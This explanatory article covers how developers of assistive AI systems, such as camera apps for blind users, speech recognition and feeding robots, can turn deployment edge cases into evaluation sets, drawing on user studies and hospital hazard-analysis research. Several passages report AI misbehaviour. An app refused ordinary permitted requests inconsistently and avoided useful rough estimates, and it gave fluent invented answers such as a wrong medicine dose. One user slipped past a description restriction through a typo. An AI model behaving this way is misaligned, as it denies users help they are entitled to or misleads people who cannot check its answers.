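# Building evaluation sets from deployment edge cases for assistive AI systems

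## Assistive AI systems and the supervised phase of deployment

Assistive technology refers to products that maintain or improve a person's ability to see, hear, communicate, move, think or look after themselves, and to the services related to those products. Examples include wheelchairs, hearing aids and speech recognition software. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports in *Assistive technology* (2024) that more than 2.5 billion people need at least one such product. An assistive AI system performs part of an everyday task for a person who cannot easily do or check that part alone. Some developers first release such a system with a human supervisor who can step in, and the failures the supervisor catches can become test material for later versions.

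### Three examples

One kind of assistive AI system is a camera app for blind people. The user photographs a packet of pasta, a multimodal language model (one that takes in images as well as text) describes it, and the user asks how long to boil it. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app of this kind for two weeks in late 2024. The study collected 551 uses. The app ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the pattern of errors is more useful. Of the short descriptions that followed each photo, 91.8% contained nothing invented. The app did worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. When the follow-up concerned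 text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one detail with no basis in the picture. Some of these errors were small but dangerous, such as reading 100mg on a medicine as 200mg.

Speech recognition for a person with impaired speech turns what the speaker says into text, or into a synthetic voice that strangers can understand. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, dropped or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. According to the studies that *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reviews, the rate frequently exceeds 30% for people with moderate dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control behind speech, and 60% for severe cases. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that the lowest error rates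 fell threefold for dysarthric speech and fivefold for other speech between 2008 and 2023, so the relative gap grew.

One solution is to adapt the software to a single person's voice. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) further trained OpenAI's freely available Whisper model on recordings of Condado, who has cerebral palsy. The error rate of the larger version they tried fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Condado now has a phone app that repeats his sentences in a synthetic voice after about two seconds. Some of the remaining errors are harmless because the app reads the text aloud. If the software writes "I scream" for "ice cream", the listener still hears the right thing.

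A feeding robot picks up a bite of food and brings it to the mouth of someone who cannot use their arms. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes testing one outside the laboratory. Six people with motor impairments ate a meal with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, and one of them then used it at home for five days and ten meals. Even timing a bite is hard. Human caregivers judge when to offer one from head movements, chewing and talk, and *WAFFLE* (2025) used wearable sensors to let a robot do something similar.

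### What sets the user apart

Most people who use AI can check at least the simple things. But a blind person who asks an app to read a label usually can't check the answer by looking at the label, as a sighted person could. The difficulty of checking varies a good deal between the three examples. Condado hears the synthetic voice and repeats himself when it gets a sentence wrong, and a sighted person at a meal can see the fork coming.

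In the camera study, participants rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction, despite an error rate above one in five. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that low satisfaction typically came from failures where the user already had some idea of the right answer. One man gave the lowest score after the app misread an aircraft seat number, which led to confusion at boarding. Users who never learn of a mistake have no reason to lower their rating for it. The researchers had asked participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, but participants still used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and look for allergens.

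These users also differ from others in what they would have without the system. Sometimes they would have nothing. WHO reports that as few as 3% of people in some low-income countries have the assistive products they need, compared with 90% in some high-income ones. Sometimes they would rely on another person. The care-home residents who tried a new utensil for *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) all depended on a caregiver every day to eat, and *WAFFLE* cites research in which being fed by someone else brought anxiety, self-consciousness and a sense of being a burden. Condado's alternative was to type slowly while the other person lost patience. An error rate of one word in eight, which would annoy most people who dictate their email, was low enough for him to hold a conversation.

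These two facts have conflicting implications. If users cannot see the system's errors, that is a reason to keep a human in place who can. But if people have no other help, every month of delay and every restriction on how many can use the system leaves some of them without any. A supervised phase is a compromise, a period of real use in which a human supervisor watches the system's work and can correct it or take over.

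### Four degrees of system autonomy

System autonomy is a system's freedom to act without a human check. Four degrees of autonomy are enough to describe assistive systems. Aira, a US company that serves blind and low-vision people, has offered the first three and helped build an example of the fourth.

1. **A human does the task.** The user's phone streams live video to a professional interpreter, who describes, reads or guides. This is the service that Aira (2024) describes as the core of its app.
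2. **The AI does the task and a human watches every session.** Aira and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began testing an AI interpreter on these terms in 2025. Danielsen (2025), in *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project*, describes a human agent who is silently present throughout, and whom either the agent's own judgement or the user's request can bring into the conversation.
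3. **The AI does the task and a human checks on request.** Aira's Access AI describes a photo that the user uploads. If the user asks, an interpreter looks at the same photo and confirms or corrects the description.
4. **The AI does the task alone.** Google released Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live voice assistant that describes what the phone's camera sees, in October 2026. Digital Trends, in *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility*, mentions no human on the line, and reports Google's warning not to rely on it for navigation or for detecting obstacles.

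The degree of supervision depends more on the task than on the product. *Introducing Project Astra*, Aira's guide for people who test the AI interpreter, rules out outdoor navigation and crossing intersections, and leaves unsupported tasks to Aira's human interpreters. A year into the testing, Aira's chief executive, Troy Otillio, told Semafor that the company had no plans to let go any of its few hundred human agents (*How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible*, 2026). His example of a task still too hard for AI was telling a user how many stairs are left in a staircase. So one person may move between several degrees of supervision in an afternoon. Companies also don't have to adopt the degrees in order. Aira announced its check on request in 2024, a year before the AI interpreter with a human on every call.

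For the errors that matter most, the third degree is much closer to the fourth than to the second. A check on request works only if the user suspects an error, and a user who hears a wrong dose stated fluently and specifically has little reason to. Constant watching relies instead on the supervisor's attention, which can lapse, but the supervisor can at least see the label.

### The user's independence is a separate matter

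According to the WHO's *Improving access to Assistive Technology*, the primary purpose of assistive products is to maintain or improve a person's "functioning and independence". Making the system more autonomous often makes the person more independent, but not always. An AI interpreter is cheaper to run than a human one, and Semafor reports that Aira plans to lower its prices as a result, which should mean more help for people who now ration it. More autonomy can also give the person more privacy. Aira does not intend its supervised programme for financial information, so a blind person who wants to read a bank statement has to use something else, and may prefer an app with nobody watching.

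The feeding robot shows that a system's autonomy and its user's independence do not always increase together. One lesson Nanavati and colleagues draw is that meals will depart from the plan, and that "variable autonomy" lets users overcome this by taking over more of the control when the robot gets something wrong. The system then has less autonomy, but the user has more independence because they do not have to call anyone. Similarly, earlier research cited in *WAFFLE* found that users value having several ways to trigger a bite. A robot that decided the timing entirely by itself would be more autonomous but might well leave the user with less control over the meal.

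An assistive system may nominally no longer need a human while its user still does. For example, after a developer removes the supervisor, the user may have to ask a neighbour to double-check every label.

### Training data, evaluation sets and live monitoring

Recordings of real use can serve as training data, as an evaluation set, or for live monitoring. Developers use training data to adjust the model. They keep the evaluation set out of training and use it to judge the system. Each recorded case in the evaluation set has a label, which is a human judgement of what was in front of the camera and what a right answer would have been. Live monitoring means watching the system while people use it.

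Condado and Lobo took unusual care for a two-person project to keep their training and test data separate. Condado wrote and recorded 765 samples, a little under three and a half hours of speech. They used 85% of these to train the model and the rest to choose between versions of it. For the test, Lobo wrote 100 new sentences without having seen any of the others, and Condado checked that none happened to match the training material. He recorded them on a different day so that tiredness or room conditions would not carry over. They did not use the test sentences for any decision during training. Without this separation, a model that had memorised Condado's sentences would have scored very well, and the test would not have measured how well it handles sentences he has not said yet.

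Even a well-controlled test can miss important problems. This one used sentences read aloud in an office, and Condado and Lobo say that a controlled comparison with spontaneous conversation remains to be done. Monitoring fills some of that gap because it covers whatever people do with the system, and it can catch a mistake in time to help the user. But it can't easily be used to compare two versions, because the tasks change from day to day and a week with fewer errors may mean a better model or just easier questions. A fixed evaluation set makes that comparison easier by giving both versions the same cases.

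In a supervised phase, monitoring, training and evaluation can all draw on the same sessions, and this is where they get mixed up. The interpreter on the call does the monitoring. Under Aira's *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service*, the company also shares session recordings with its AI partner to train the model. Infobae's *Gemini 4 Live está ayudando a usuarios con discapacidad visual a describir* (2026) reports that Aira's engineers and Google DeepMind also used real first-person footage from blind users to evaluate a newer feature, which speaks up unprompted when the scene changes. A recording used in training can no longer give a fair test of the model it trained, so somebody has to decide early which use each recording is for.

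### One case from start to finish

Aira's *Project Astra* page suggests "Is this milk expired?" as one of the questions prospective testers could ask. In an invented example, a blind user holds a carton up to the phone on 6 October and asks this question. The carton is dated 3 October, but a crease runs through the digit, so the model reads it as an 8 and the app says the milk has two days left. The user cannot see the mistake, and the milk may still smell fine. An interpreter watching the session interrupts and reads out the right date, which is called a takeover. Afterwards, a reviewer replays the recording and labels it with the question, the true date, the app's answer, and a judgement that the user would probably have drunk the milk if the interpreter had not stepped in. The reviewer also notes the crease, because it makes this an edge case, a situation that breaks an assumption in the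 design (here, that print lies flat). The recording and its label go into the evaluation set, and the people who train the model never receive them. Some months later, the developer tests a new version on the same video, along with several hundred other cases, and it reads the date correctly. The developer includes this result in a document arguing that interpreters no longer need to watch sessions about food labels, and someone at the company has to decide whether to accept that argument.

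## What counts as an edge case

An edge case is any situation in real use that breaks a design assumption, as the creased milk carton did, whether or not the system then fails. The assumption may be about the object in front of the camera, the user (for example, that they have a free hand for the phone), or the time available for an answer. Designers write down some of these assumptions, but others are implicit in the choice of training data, and nobody notices them until a user breaks one.

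### Edge cases and corner cases in driving

Much of the writing on edge cases comes from self-driving cars, where the term commonly means an unexpected and rare event. In Tech Brew (2026), Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball.

Engineers also speak of corner cases, but they disagree about how these differ from edge cases. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a rare but plausible value of one parameter, and a corner case as a combination of such values. A very low sun would be an edge case, and a very low sun over a flooded road would be a corner case. But Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes a definition in which corner cases combine *normal* conditions. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated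 Driving* (2024) found no unified definition and covered both terms because researchers often use them interchangeably. The distinction matters little if the question is whether an assumption broke.

The second definition comes from Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. In slides from a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) called edge cases "the stuff you didn't think of". His more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* instead defines them as things that are under-represented in the training data or missing from it, even if they are common on the street. For example, although yellow raincoats are not rare, his team once found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

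This is close to defining edge cases by broken assumptions, but training data is only one place assumptions are found. Koopman also holds that any mistake by a self-driving car is by definition an edge case, equipment defects aside. That seems too broad for building a test set. A model will sometimes misread a flat, well-lit label of the kind it was trained on. The misreading belongs in the error rate, but it doesn't reveal anything the designers failed to consider.

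*A-Eye* (2022) describes a more practical rule. A safety driver watches the road while someone else drives, and whatever makes the safety driver intervene counts as a corner case. For an assistive system, the equivalent would be to count every takeover. This is convenient, but it leaves out every odd situation that the system happened to get through without a takeover, and it includes takeovers that were unnecessary.

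### Rarity, difficulty, scope and harm

People often use "edge case" to mean a rare case, but a situation that is rare for each user can be common across a whole service. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, cites a definition in which "rare" situations happen often enough across a whole fleet to be a problem but are absent from the design documents. Similarly, a crease may affect only one carton in fifty and still come up every day in a service with thousands of users.

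Difficult cases are not necessarily edge cases. The ingredients list on a small round jar is hard to read, but any designer of a label reader will have thought of it. Conversely, a user who holds up two cartons and asks which one to open first poses a fairly easy problem, but it may still break the assumption that each question is about one object.

Some requests fall outside a system's intended scope, meaning the tasks, users and conditions for which the developer says it may be used. Such requests are not necessarily unexpected. For example, Aira's guide for testers rules out crossing intersections, so a request for help crossing one is out of scope, but Aira had clearly thought of that situation.

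Confusing edge cases with serious ones probably does the most damage, because it affects which cases people collect. A misread medicine dose is serious even if the case was an ordinary one, with a flat box and sharp print. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic* looks for edge cases in US crash reports partly by searching for high-risk keywords, which favours events that sound dangerous. This approach can easily miss a strange event that ended harmlessly but may cause harm next time. The 2021 review avoids the problem by using a separate term, "critical scenario", for a situation that carries a potential risk of harm.

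### The ISO 21448 grid

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) is an international standard that covers harm that arises when nothing has broken. The cause is an "insufficiency" in what the designers specified or in how well the system performs. An app that misreads a creased date has this kind of problem, because it is working as its developers built it.

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the designers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *What Is ISO 21448?*, a guide by the consultancy Validas, explains that "unknown" means nobody considered the situation during design. The examples below are invented, and the area numbers come from ISO's 2021 draft of the standard.

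| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A flat, sharp label, which the app reads correctly | An upside-down carton, which the app happens to read correctly |
| **Hazardous** | Glare on a label, which the app is known to misread (Area 2) | A crease through the date, before anyone has noticed the problem (Area 3) |

The milk carton case started in Area 3 and moved to Area 2 when the interpreter took over and a reviewer noted the crease. The app was no safer, because it still misread creased dates, but the developer could now work on the problem. Once the developer has fixed it and checked the fix, the case moves up to the known and non-hazardous cell. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a software vendor's guide, describes the aim as reducing the number of unknown and unsafe situations, especially by making them known.

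A case can also return to Area 2 if a model update undoes an earlier fix. Changes in the world create new edge cases too. The 2024 survey gives the example of e-scooters, which were an edge case when they first appeared on the roads. For an assistive app, a new style of packaging might be an edge case. The draft standard therefore includes a chapter on what to observe after release.

A case may stop being an edge case once the designers have dealt with it. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) accepts that anything added to the training data is no longer a corner case. Applying this rule strictly to an evaluation set would empty the set as the designers learned from it. Judging each case against the design in use on the day of the session is more practical.

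The grid also shows that any set of recorded cases is limited to known ones. A developer can test the cases in Area 2 one at a time, but can only estimate the size of Area 3.

### Four hard examples

Whether a blurred photo is an edge case depends on what the system was designed to handle. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, by Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, presents 8,900 photos taken by blind people who wanted to know what was in them. The paper compares these with ImageNet, a standard benchmark for image recognition, and with ImageNet-C, a version with artificial blur and other damage. A lamp that is blurred and half out of the frame is unusual in ImageNet, but ordinary for someone who cannot see the screen. If a developer puts a model built for ImageNet-style photos unchanged into an app for blind people, blurred photos are edge cases even if they arrive every few minutes.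 They are not edge cases for an app whose developers planned for blur. This difference matters in practice because the models tested in the paper struggled with such photos.

Suppose a user standing at a kerb asks an app whether it is safe to cross, which the terms of use prohibit. ISO (2019), in the forerunner of ISO 21448, counted reasonably foreseeable misuse as a possible cause of hazards and excluded only deliberate alteration of the system. By that standard, developers can't ignore the request just because they prohibited it. The request is an edge case if the designers were relying on the terms of use to stop people from asking, but if the app declines and passes the user to a human interpreter as they intended, no assumption has failed. Either way, the right answer to record is the refusal and handover, because crediting the app for describing the traffic accurately would reward it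 for going outside its scope.

**A lucky answer.** Suppose the crease had made the model equally likely to read a 3 or an 8, and it had read 3. The user would have thrown the milk away, and the interpreter would have had no reason to step in. This would still be an edge case, because the print wasn't flat. As Koopman puts it, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." Hospitals have a similar concept, the near miss, which *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) defines as an event that could have led to harm but did not, either by chance or because someone intercepted it. One way to tell luck from competence is to run the system on the same recording several times, and on other creased cartons.

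A correct answer that comes too late is an edge case. For example, a blind person at a bus stop asks an app for the number of the approaching bus, and the app gives the right number just after the doors close. A reviewer who read only the transcript would mark the answer correct. The case breaks the assumption that a correct answer will arrive in time, so the label has to include when the answer stopped being useful.

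### How designers anticipate cases

Designers try to find edge cases before anyone meets them. Prospective hazard analysis covers methods in which a team goes through a process and asks what could go wrong. The best-known method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which 48 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used. The team maps the process and lists the ways each step could fail, called failure modes. It then scores each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the team works on the highest numbers first.

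For the milk carton, a team might score a misread date 6 for severity, 5 for probability and 9 for detection, for a product of 270. The detection score is high because a blind user cannot see the mistake. A team that had a sighted user in mind might give detection a 3, which would reduce the product to 90 and move the same failure far down the list.

Multiplying the scores is dubious in any case, because they only rank things. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not twice as bad (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*). With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give the same product as 8, 3 and 8, which is 192, but adding one point of severity raises the first product by 64 and the second by 24. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) gives an example from a cancer centre,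 where calling the wrong patient in for radiotherapy scored the maximum 10 for severity but ranked 31st of 36 because it was unlikely and easy to catch.

Other methods are less formal. In the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step. For AI systems, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* suggests prompts such as what has gone wrong before and how someone could misuse the system. Designers also write personas, which are profiles of imaginary users, such as a 70-year-old woman who lost her sight last year and whose hands shake. A persona has only the traits its author thought to include. In laboratory trials, real people try the system on set tasks. These trials can reveal things no one anticipated, but the researchers still choose the tasks and usually the lighting.

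### How many incidents did the predictions cover?

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how well people predict failures, because they keep records of incidents. In 2009, two teams in one English hospital trust each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Shebl and colleagues compared the results with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of the 22 incidents that met the study's criteria, the teams had identified the type of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

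Three radiotherapy studies found similar proportions: Gilmore and Rowbottom's, Kornek's, and *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* by Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015).

| Study | Process | Recorded incidents | Foreseen by the FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two hospital antibiotics | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Planning of stereotactic radiotherapy | 33 | 20 (61%) |
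| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | External beam radiotherapy | 133 | 91 (68%) |

The FMEA missed 13 of the 33 recorded events, or 39%. Yang and colleagues report 17% because they divided the 13 missed events by all 76 failures on either list, including 43 that nobody had reported.

Even the figures in the table may overstate how well the method works. Shebl's and Yang's incidents were already on file, so team members could have remembered some of them. Kornek and colleagues ran a fairer test by collecting their reports over the 15 months after the analysis. But 68 of those reports concerned a single failure mode, in which an organ was missing from the treatment plan or wrongly marked on it. Of the other 65, only about 23 had been anticipated in the FMEA. A team that predicts one very common failure will score well on incidents even if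 it misses most other kinds of failure, which an evaluation set also needs to cover.

The teams also tended to miss delays and omissions. Nine of the 13 unforeseen incidents in Gilmore and Rowbottom's study were delays or problems with appointment times, and two were scans that staff had failed to take. Gilmore and Rowbottom say the team had talked mainly about wrong actions and less about delays or omissions. Together with the omitted doses in Shebl's study, this suggests that designers of an AI interpreter will foresee a wrong description more readily than a late one or a failure to mention the wet-floor sign.

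It is less clear whether the missed failures are the minor ones. Yang and colleagues found the missed failures significantly less severe than those the FMEA had identified. Kornek and colleagues found no difference in risk priority between the original failure modes and the 16 they added, but they had deliberately left out trivial ones.

### Two teams, two lists

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested whether two methods would at least agree with each other. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, assessed a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They worked from the same diagram with the same facilitators on the same day. One group used SWIFT for two hours and found 61 risks. The other used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours and found 72. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks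 fully matched a risk on the FMEA list, and another 11 partially matched. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list.

Potts and colleagues use the overlap to roughly estimate the total number of risks. If each group found about a third of what the other found, each probably found about a third of everything. This gives an estimated total of 190, of which the two lists together contain about 110. The method assumes that the groups searched independently and that all risks are equally easy to find. Since the groups shared a diagram and facilitators, and some risks are more obvious than others, the true total is probably higher.

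The shared diagram also led both groups to largely miss the risks that arise where patients pass between services, because it covered only the steps the service controlled. Earlier investigations had found the most serious risks at those points. The FMEA group did raise the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" it because it didn't fit the structure. This comparison with earlier work was informal, and with five people in each group, some of the disagreement may reflect who took part. Still, an assistive system has similar boundaries. A map of the steps inside an app will probably leave out the friend who reads the label differently, or the shop that changes its packaging.

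### The incident record is incomplete too

One objection to all these comparisons is that incident databases are a poor record of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events that a systematic review of patient records found. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's study, physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports and doctors filed none.

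So the true coverage of the predictions could be higher or lower than 60-odd percent. It would be higher if staff don't bother to report familiar problems. It could be lower if staff mostly report what they already recognise as a failure, because the unreported incidents may then include many that no one thought of. Kornek's reporting screen could have encouraged this, since it gave staff a list of the predicted failures to choose from.

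A lack of reports does not show that a prediction was wrong, either. Nobody reported 12 of Kornek's 23 original failure modes in 15 months. Some were probably too rare to have come up, but for the others it was unclear whether the precautions were working or staff were not reporting. Yang's 43 unreported failures raise the same problem, and some of them were potentially severe. An evaluation set built from incidents alone would omit all of these failures, so it makes sense to stage some of the predicted cases and add them, marked as staged.

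## How the cases users meet differ from those designers foresee

The hospital studies could compare a list of predictions with a list of incidents. The user studies of assistive AI in this section have no list of predictions, because the researchers did not ask developers beforehand what they expected to go wrong. But one can often infer designers' assumptions from the product. If an app describes every photo before the user can ask anything, its designers probably thought that people mostly want to know what is in front of them. If the terms of use forbid using the app for navigation, its makers presumably hoped that users would not use it that way.

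Real users break these assumptions with the photos they take, the questions they ask and the way they work through a task. They also use the answers in ways the designers may not have foreseen.

### Blurred, sideways and half out of frame

Much of what researchers know about blind people's photos comes from VizWiz, a 2010 app that sent a user's photo and question to a sighted person for an answer. Researchers later turned the photos into public datasets, including the set of 8,900 described earlier. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, point to earlier work in which researchers labelled bad photos "other", left them out of the analysis or postponed them to a future study. Yet a large share of the photos blind people take are bad. In one set of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging, only 46% were legible.

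To find out how much each defect matters, Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 VizWiz photos and picked out those showing a single packaged product, such as a can of soup or a box of tea. They kept 729 photos with no defects and 1,130 that at least four out of five crowd workers had marked as blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed. They had four models describe every photo: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute's Molmo 72B.

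Four researchers marked the 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written each one. A caption had to get the product, the brand and the variety right, so "Diet Coke" for a can of Coke Zero counted as wrong.

| Defect in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
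| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any defect | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 was wrong on about one in 67 clean photos and one in four defective ones, even though the researchers had kept only photos that most of the crowd workers could still describe. The wrong answers often sounded plausible. All four models misidentified the brand of a badly framed 12-pack of Sprite Zero. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole strawberries in syrup, and even mentioned a picture of strawberries on the label.

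Small differences between photos could change whether a model identified an object. All four models failed to identify a blurred, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was out of the frame. Three of them identified it in a second photo with the whole "M" visible. A blind user has no way to know which of the two photos they have taken.

Most of the defective photos (59%) had more than one defect, and the effect of two together is hard to predict from the effect of each alone. Garg and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds that a caption is correct. For GPT-4.1 and a clean photo of a package with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text, the fitted value is 3.64, or a 97% chance of a correct caption. Blur lowers the value by 2.14 and bad framing lowers it by 1.86. If these effects added up, the value for a photo with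 both defects would be −0.36, or a 41% chance. But the regression also has a term for the combination, which adds 1.19 and brings the prediction to 0.83, or 70%, close to the 71% in the table.

So the second defect does less damage than the first. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photo is bad enough, the models struggle with it whatever else is wrong. Developers therefore need evaluation sets that include photos with combined defects, because testing blur and framing separately would have given the wrong estimate of their combined effect. Even here, some combinations have few photos. The 57.3% for blur and rotation rests on 75 photos, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 46% to 69%, and the result doesn't show that blur and rotation are worse than all three defects together.

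One problem that users reported did not appear in the test results. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people that Garg and colleagues ran in March 2025, respondents complained about bottles and cans, whose text curves out of view. But GPT-4.1 identified the product in 77.1% of the defective photos with rounded labels, slightly more than the 73.9% for packages with neither a rounded label nor a large text panel. The complaints and the results can both be valid, since one respondent was trying to read all the instructions on a bottle of eye drops, whereas the test only required the model to identify the product.

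The test also excludes questions about expiry dates and ingredient lists, like the one about the milk carton, because Garg and colleagues could not label them reliably. The proportion of bad photos reflects how they picked the set, so no single accuracy figure applies to real use. If a fifth of a user's photos were as bad as these and the rest were clean, GPT-4.1 would get about 94% right. If three-fifths were bad, it would get 84%.

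All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones probably do better. A developer could test this, since the dataset is public. But the underlying VizWiz photos have also been public for years, and newer models may have been trained on them.

### What people ask about

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 11 blind people use Be My AI, the photo-description feature of the Be My Eyes app, for ten days and send in at least 25 conversations each. Including five practice conversations per person in the laboratory, the study collected 418 conversations, with a median of three turns and a maximum of 21.

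The researchers sorted the questions by a scheme from an earlier study of VizWiz. In that study, 44% of questions asked what something was, compared with only 9% for Be My AI. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues think this is because the app describes each photo straight away, so the user already has some kind of answer. People followed up in 40% of the diary conversations by asking for more description, in 20% by asking the app to read particular text, and in another 10% by asking where something was or which way it was facing. The VizWiz scheme had no category for questions about location or direction, and the app's terms say it is not meant as a mobility aid.

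This comparison shows that the questions users ask depend partly on the product. An evaluation set that copied the VizWiz proportions would devote nearly half its cases to a question that Be My AI users rarely need to ask, and would contain nothing about location. The same mismatch can arise between two versions of one app if the developer changes what the app does first.

The automatic description poorly matched what users wanted. Users cannot send a question with the first photo, and six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One woman looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room had to listen to a description of the room first. In the diaries, the median conversation contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app, which a blind user has to hear read aloud.

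People also ask for judgement when the designers planned for description. Robinson (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, describes a participant who photographed sausages in a pan and asked whether they were brown yet. The app described some slightly pink spots. He took about four photos before the sausages were done, but he had wanted advice, such as to stir them and wait five more minutes. Every answer he got may have been accurate. A reviewer who scored them one at a time would then find nothing wrong, and might miss that the conversation as a whole served him poorly.

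One participant asked for the dimensions of a sofa because she needed to buy a cover, and another asked how deep the snow looked. The app tended to avoid guessing at measurements. Its designers may have seen refusing as the cautious choice, but a rough guess at the snow's depth could be more useful than none to someone about to step outside.

The camera study that opened this reference shows how varied these purposes are. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues sorted the 551 uses by goal, weighting them so that heavy users did not dominate. Identifying something was the most common goal at 21%, and reading text or graphics came next at 14%. After that the categories are small and the examples become hard to predict:

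- A Paralympic athlete checked that her guide dog was still beside the treadmill.
- A man who had left furniture on the pavement for collection asked whether it had gone.
- A potter started 46 conversations, many of them about how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person.
- Eight of the 20 participants pointed the phone at their own computer when the screen reader failed.

A design team could have thought of any of these, but it is unlikely to have thought of all of them.

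Strange uses were not necessarily the ones that went wrong, though. The participants asked 549 follow-up questions that their photos contained enough information to answer. The app did worst on the 156 about text, an easily foreseeable use. Besides inventing the details already mentioned, it declined to answer 18% of these questions and got only 41% fully or partly right. It correctly answered 77% of the questions about visual features such as colour. This fits the distinction between edge cases and difficult ones, since a developer who collected only surprising cases would have missed the app's biggest weakness.

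The researchers' design contributed to the gap between the app's good descriptions and its poor answers. They had instructed the model, GPT-4o, to keep the first description to one sentence because they wanted to see what people would ask next, so users had to ask a follow-up question to get any detail. It is also much easier to describe a box of pasta in one sentence than to give its cooking time correctly.

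Participants asked another 77 questions, about one in eight of the total, that could not be answered from their photos. The right response is to say so and help the user take a better picture. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that when text was unreadable, the app tried to give a confident-sounding answer instead of declining. In the Be My AI diaries, about 10% of the conversations became answerable after further photos, while 5% remained unanswerable. An evaluation set of single photos can't capture this recovery.

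### Private questions and the human on the line

Some purposes may never come up while a human is watching. In Garg's survey, 56% of respondents said they would mostly or always use AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, and some said they were embarrassed to discuss personal matters with a real person. About one in six uses in the camera study involved sensitive content such as medical details, financial information or people's faces.

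This is a problem for learning from a supervised phase. If people avoid showing a pregnancy test or a bank letter to a service with an interpreter on the call, the recordings will contain few such cases, and these cases will start to arrive when the developer removes the interpreter. The preference is not uniform, since 47% of the same respondents leaned towards human help when the concern was data security. One of them called the choice a "catch-22", because the AI company stores the photo and the human might copy down the information.

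Sensitive content also produced some of the least predictable behaviour in the camera study. The app refused some participants' requests to read names and addresses on their post, but it read one man the full text of a letter containing details of his salary. It repeatedly declined to describe one woman's eye colour, while others got descriptions of their own appearance without difficulty. One man accidentally got round the restriction on describing people when a typing error turned his request into "Discord a man there", a prompt that no one designing a test of the refusals would have written.

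### Working through a task with an AI

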